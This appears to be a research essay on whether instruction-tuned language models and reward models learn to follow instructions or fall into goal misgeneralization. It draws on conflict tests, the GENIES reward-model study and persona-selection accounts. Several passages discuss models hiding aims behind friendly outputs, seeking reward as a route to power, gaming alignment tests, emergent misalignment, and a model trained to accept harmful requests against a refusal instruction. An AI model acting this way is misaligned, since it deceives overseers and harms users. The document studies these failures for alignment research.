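When a model gives the usual answer to an unusual request, it may have missed the change in the instruction, noticed it but been unable to carry it out, or followed a habit that the instruction didn't override. The failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) tried to separate such causes in a related setting, where the developer and the user ask for different tasks and the developer has priority. Before answering, the models stated how they interpreted the tasks and which one they would do.

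Before any extra training, six models fully complied with the developer's task between 9.7% and 55.0% of the time. When answers matched neither task, the most common problem for eight of nine models was choosing the right task but doing it wrong. The exception was Gemma 4 12B, where 53.9% of these failures came from misidentifying the instructions and only 6.2% from choosing the wrong task.

This makes inability a serious explanation for small and medium-sized models, but it doesn't explain the results on film reviews. The analysis left out answers that correctly completed the lower-priority task, which are the closest equivalent to giving a review's true sentiment when the instruction asks for the opposite. A model's stated choice may also not reflect how it produced its answer.

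Explaining why models obey these instructions is harder than explaining why they fail. Qwen3.5 and the other recent models went through their developers' full post-training, so we can't attribute their success to instruction tuning alone.

Three of the model families that Li and colleagues tested, Flan-T5, OPT-IML and Vicuna, had supervised tuning without reinforcement learning, so they come closer to isolating the effect of supervised tuning. All three did worse than random guessing when the ordinary label names were swapped, even with step-by-step reasoning. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML learned from collections of standard labelled tasks, where the ordinary label is nearly always the right answer, so the training did little to teach them anything else. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because the largest OPT-IML model has 30 billion parameters, slightly more than the Qwen3.5 model that obeyed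 almost every time. But that Qwen model also had much better pretraining and more varied tuning data, and the tests weren't identical.

Comparisons with base models are rare. Lim and Lim included five pairs of base and tuned models. On the harder exam, tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 30 points with Roman numerals, 14 with letters and 1 with numbers, which suggests that the model mainly learned to use the requested labels. Each pair was compared with and without worked examples, and tuning raised average accuracy in nine of these ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label formats in only five. The base models already performed unevenly in the same way, so tuning didn't create the unevenness. However, changing a label's format doesn't change the task, and none of these models was asked for a wrong answer.

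The missing experiment would tune separate copies of one base model on full instructions, on lists of labels, and on responses alone, then give the same conflict test to every copy and to the base model. The base model wouldn't need to write in the right format, because Farajidizaji and Raina's method for sentiment and multiple-choice questions only compares the probabilities of permitted answers. If tuning on full instructions teaches a model to obey them, that copy should fail much less often than the others. If pretraining already supplies the ability, the copy tuned on responses alone should obey about as often as the one tuned on full instructions, and the base model should also change its answer when the instruction changes.

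## Is a learned output format a case of goal misgeneralization?

When told to choose a wrong answer, Qwen3.5-2B still chose the right one for 98% of the reading questions it could answer. It may have learned an unintended goal, such as answering every question correctly, or it may lack the ability to follow the instruction. Improving a model's ability can help in the second case but can make the problem worse in the first. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned measure of success. A better model of the world usually makes such a system more competent, but if its measure of success is biased, it may just become more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

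### Conditions for goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the term to agents that keep their skills in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent might still avoid obstacles but head for the wrong place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system. Under their definition, all of these must be true:

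- The feedback in training was correct, and the model's behaviour there fitted both the intended goal and an unintended one.
- In the new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behaviour in the new situation fits the unintended goal and not the intended one.

Under one definition, a model is capable of a task if people could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training it from scratch. Changing the prompt counts as tuning. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

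In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training, it could follow a bot that knew the order, which was as effective as working out the order itself. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralization.

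In another example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked the user for their values before answering. Given 6 + 2, Gopher generated the question "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but Gopher followed the pattern of the examples instead. Gopher could do the sum, so the unintended goal was to follow the format of asking a question before answering.

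Gopher learned this from a prompt, without any tuning. Shah and colleagues also designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

### Which instruction-tuning results qualify

After tuning on one instance per task, T5-Large gave permitted labels but scored about the same as random guessing. It apparently lacked the competence to tell the labels apart. Guessing also does worse in training than the intended goal, because a model that guesses has a much higher loss than one that is confident in the correct label.

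A model that does the usual task when asked for another comes closer to goal misgeneralization. The Qwen model's answers to the reading questions were consistent with a different goal, but there is no clear evidence that it could have followed the instructions. The 9-billion-parameter version is a better candidate. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked it for the opposite sentiment of financial news, it mostly obeyed one wording of the instruction and mostly ignored another. The definition counts a change of prompt as tuning, so this model had the capability to obey.

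Farajidizaji and Raina tested finished models and did not examine the training data. If that data included many requests for deliberately wrong answers, with responses that complied, then training did separate the two goals. The models would still have failed to generalize, but not because training never distinguished the goals.

Response tuning produced the opposite of goal misgeneralization. Hewitt and colleagues' models did what users wanted even though their training didn't require it. The models also made mistakes, but these were scattered and didn't reflect another goal.

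The same applies to many failures on unfamiliar constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that most models overfit to the small set of checkable constraints in popular tests and generalize poorly to new ones. A model that fails one of the 58 new constraints in the paper's own test may be unable to meet it. Wrong answers that consistently satisfied some other rule, such as the constraint the model was trained on most, would be better evidence of an unintended goal.

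Shah and colleagues suggest InstructGPT as a possible case of goal misgeneralization because it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have consisted mostly of harmless questions, for which an informative answer is also a harmless one. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing. In that case the feedback itself would have been wrong, which is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues consider the case unresolved.

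### Four rules a model might have learned

A tuned model could be following the instruction, giving any allowed answer, doing the familiar task, or writing what a helpful assistant would write. The table shows what one would expect if a model had learned only one of these rules:

| Rule | Definition reduced to a list of labels, with worked examples | Tuning on responses alone, then a new request | Instruction to give the opposite of the usual answer |
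| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the instruction | Correct answers if the examples reveal the task | A response that meets the request in detail | The opposite answer |
| Give any allowed answer | Permitted labels, no more accurate than guessing | Text like the training responses, on any subject | Either label |
| Do the familiar task | Correct answers if the task is recognisable | Good responses to common kinds of request | The usual answer |
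| Write as a helpful assistant would | Correct answers, perhaps with an explanation | Helpful responses, with some refusals | The opposite answer, or an objection |
| What the experiment can distinguish | "Any allowed answer" from the other rules | "Any allowed answer" from the other rules | "Familiar task" from "follow the instruction" |

The results are evidence against the rule of giving any allowed answer. LLaMA scored 14 points above guessing when Kung and Peng trained and tested it with lists of labels, and response-tuned models wrote answers relevant to the request. Neither experiment helps much in distinguishing the remaining rules. In the conflict tests, the smallest Qwen3.5 models mostly did the familiar task and the largest mostly followed the instruction. A model can also apply different rules to different tasks, as GPT-4 did when it swapped labels for film reviews but not for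 inference.

None of these experiments clearly separates following instructions from writing as a helpful assistant would, because a helpful assistant usually does what the user asks. To distinguish them, researchers need requests where obeying and being helpful lead to different responses, such as a request for an unhelpful answer.

### Do reward models learn to judge obedience?

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) included requests like this in their study of reward models, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They define instruction-following as reliably avoiding egregious violations of an instruction under any commonsense reading of it.

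They replaced LLaMA-30B's output layer with a new one that gives each response a single score, r. The difference between two scores determines the probability that response A is better than response B:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when they differ by 2. They tuned the model on pairs of good and bad responses to one kind of instruction, then tested it on another kind. They tried 69 such combinations. Some involved a large change of subject or difficulty, while others tested for a specific mistake, such as preferring a response because it is short.

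To avoid attributing the limits of the model's ability to tuning, they divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached after tuning on the second kind of instruction, and called the result elicitation. A model tuned on Python problems achieved 87% elicitation on US history questions and 96% on problems in an altered version of Python. Average elicitation was 85% for the large changes but only 53% for the tests of specific mistakes, which is about what guessing would achieve.

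Here are some of the results in which the training data had little to do with the mistake being tested. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy of choosing the more probable response | Accuracy after tuning on the test's kind of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Questions that invite a reasoning error | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
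| Python | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Maths | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Visual puzzles | Prompts that invite sycophancy | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The model that learned to judge history answers preferred the helpful response in almost 88% of cases where the prompt requested an unhelpful one. This fits the rule of preferring what a helpful assistant would write, and goal misgeneralization explains it much better than random errors do. The 45.6% result on offers of rewards is less informative because it is close to chance and so shows no consistent preference for another rule.

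The last column doesn't prove that the models could judge whether a response follows instructions. A reward model tuned on requests for unhelpful answers could score 100% by ignoring the instruction and always preferring the unhelpful response. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether a model has a general concept of following instructions.

### A preference for familiar text

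Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models favoured personas that resemble internet text. They compared the models' choices with a simple rule that picks the response whose tokens had the higher average probability under LLaMA. LLaMA-30B's reward models matched this rule 70% of the time but chose the correct response only 66% of the time.

A 4-point difference is small, though, and the models may not have used probability directly. If they had learned during tuning that probable responses were usually correct, they should have copied the rule's mistakes most when the rule worked well on their training data, but this correlation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that tuning draws on features common in pretraining data, such as an agreeable character, but they consider their evidence for this weak too.

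In most of the cases examined, replacing just 6 of 650 training examples with examples like those in the test completely changed how the model generalized, apparently because the original data fit more than one rule. But when the better response in training was always the shorter one, the model still preferred short responses even after 10% of the examples contradicted that rule.

Increasing model size from 3 to 30 billion parameters improved accuracy on the large changes of subject but not, on average, on the tests of specific mistakes. The best of the other methods, which compared the model's internal states for good and bad responses, did no better than guessing on 6 of the 15 hardest combinations.

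Later research also found that reward models keep preferences from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest. A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The pretrained models already showed a similar difference. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the base model still affected the results.

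*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested whether reward models for maths use the question when scoring solutions. Removing the question had little effect on how well they chose among several solutions, but replacing it with a different one lowered accuracy the most of the changes tested. Their scores evidently depended on whether the question and solution matched. The models could probably still score a solution without the question because its steps repeated much of the problem.

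### From scoring responses to writing them

Clymer and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models that write responses. A reward model only compares two responses, and its new output layer starts with no preference for probable text, so reversing the training labels would reverse its preferences. A generative model already favors probable text before tuning, so it could be more inclined to produce familiar answers. It is also usually tuned much more broadly than these reward models were.

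In the conflict tests, small generative models also gave correct answers when asked for wrong ones. Larger generative models followed the instruction much more often, whereas the reward models' results on specific mistakes did not improve greatly with size. The two sets of experiments used different base models, training and sizes, so they can't show whether scoring responses is inherently harder to generalize than writing them.

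Reward models' mistakes can still affect generative models through reinforcement learning. Christian and colleagues give the ideal result of that training for a request x and a response y:

p_tuned(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, β controls how strongly training follows it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1, a response scored 2 points too high becomes about 7 times as probable relative to the others. Training with a reward model that scores helpful answers higher even when the user asks for unhelpful ones would therefore teach an assistant to disobey those requests. Instruction tuning alone doesn't use a reward model, so this effect can't explain failures that appear before reinforcement learning.

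### Can a few outputs determine a model's aims?

Some researchers doubt that rewarding good behaviour is enough to determine a model's aims. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, reinforcement learning can favour several motivations equally. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, compares a model that wants reward, one that seeks reward as a means to long-term power, and one with a patchwork of habits that happen to earn reward. All three could behave identically in training but very differently afterwards. A learned output format would be one habit in such a patchwork.

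Supervised training on a few outputs seems even less likely to determine a model's aims. If a very capable model already has aims of its own and its developers train it to write that it is friendly and wouldn't harm anyone, it will learn to write that, but perhaps only because those are the right words in that situation. Similarly, a pupil who has to write "I will not talk in class" a hundred times may go on talking. On this view, a model's aims come mostly from the part of training that gave it its capabilities, and brief tuning doesn't replace them.

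The best reply is that a model can infer a whole character from a few outputs. *The persona selection model* proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training is evidence about which of them the assistant is. One can write this as odds between two characters, A and B:

new odds of A to B = old odds × P(response | request, A) / P(response | request, B)

Suppose A follows instructions, while B always gives a film review's usual label. If both would give the expected label to an ordinary request with a probability of 0.99, even a thousand such examples would leave the odds of A over B unchanged. But if an example requests the opposite label and the response complies, A might give that response with a probability of 0.99 and B with 0.01, in which case the example multiplies the odds by 99. A few examples can therefore be enough if they include requests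 like this one. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the odds from pretraining.

Emergent misalignment supports this reply, since training a model on insecure code can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. OpenAI similarly describes narrow training on bad behaviour as selecting a harmful persona. In another experiment cited in *The persona selection model*, researchers trained a model on many descriptions of Pangolin as an assistant that answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. It had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so, so it had learned more than which words to write in one situation.

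The two sides disagree largely because they make different assumptions about the model being trained. The sceptical argument assumes that it already has aims, while the reply assumes that it is a predictor that can play many characters. The reply's assumption seems more plausible for a base model about to be instruction-tuned. The sceptical argument is harder to dismiss for a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks, because that training might have given it lasting aims.

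How far a trained habit spreads can also depend on the context in which the model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request). When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin habit spread widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, it mostly stayed confined to the prompt used in training.

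Habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its state without a system prompt. Across the training prompts, the distance between the two states correlated with how little a habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The researchers attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour in every context.

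They also trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%, compared with none before the training. The training had created a tendency to comply that an explicit instruction only partly overrode. However, both models were already instruction-tuned, so these experiments don't show what happens when a base model first becomes an assistant.

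### Is following instructions the natural result?

Pretraining may make some objectives much more likely than others. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that models need to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in their development. This makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations, although a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

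A similar argument supports instruction-following. Base models already connect requests with suitable responses, and the single rule "do what the request asks" covers translations, recipes and film reviews, while learning a separate habit for each would take many more rules. The largest Qwen3.5 model's success in the conflict tests fits this view, but that model had full post-training, so we don't know how much of its success came from pretraining.

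The reward-model results are a reason for caution. Pretraining can also favour helpful or familiar text over obedience, and different base models can end up with different preferences after identical training. A model may therefore generalize most naturally to a character who usually follows instructions, with exceptions that depend on the kind of text the character resembles.

"Objective" may also be the wrong word for what a tuned predictor learns. *The persona selection model* compares the language model to an author and the assistant to one of its characters. It makes more sense to attribute goals to the character than to the model that predicts the character's words. Anthropic's shorter account, *Persona selection model*, describes the untuned model's assistant as pure role-play and says the basic picture stays the same after post-training. Whether the underlying model could also have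 aims of its own is an open question.

A small model that gives the usual answer to a reading question may only be predicting text, without pursuing any goal. In ordinary text, the right answer usually follows a multiple-choice question. The model's answer can still count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, which concerns only behaviour.

The distinction between a goal and a habit matters when a model can choose how to achieve a result. An agent that wants reward would probably look for new ways to get it when they become available. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that an agent with only a collection of habits is much less likely to pursue strategies unlike those it learned. A model that only has to choose between "positive" and "negative" has no new strategies to look for, so calling its habit a goal adds little.

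Behavioural tests can't fully resolve the dispute. *From personas to intentions* warns that training could improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motivations, and calls for evidence that distinguishes between competing explanations. An instruction-conflict test provides such evidence, but only for one pair of rules on one task. It can't rule out a proxy that gives different answers only in untested situations.
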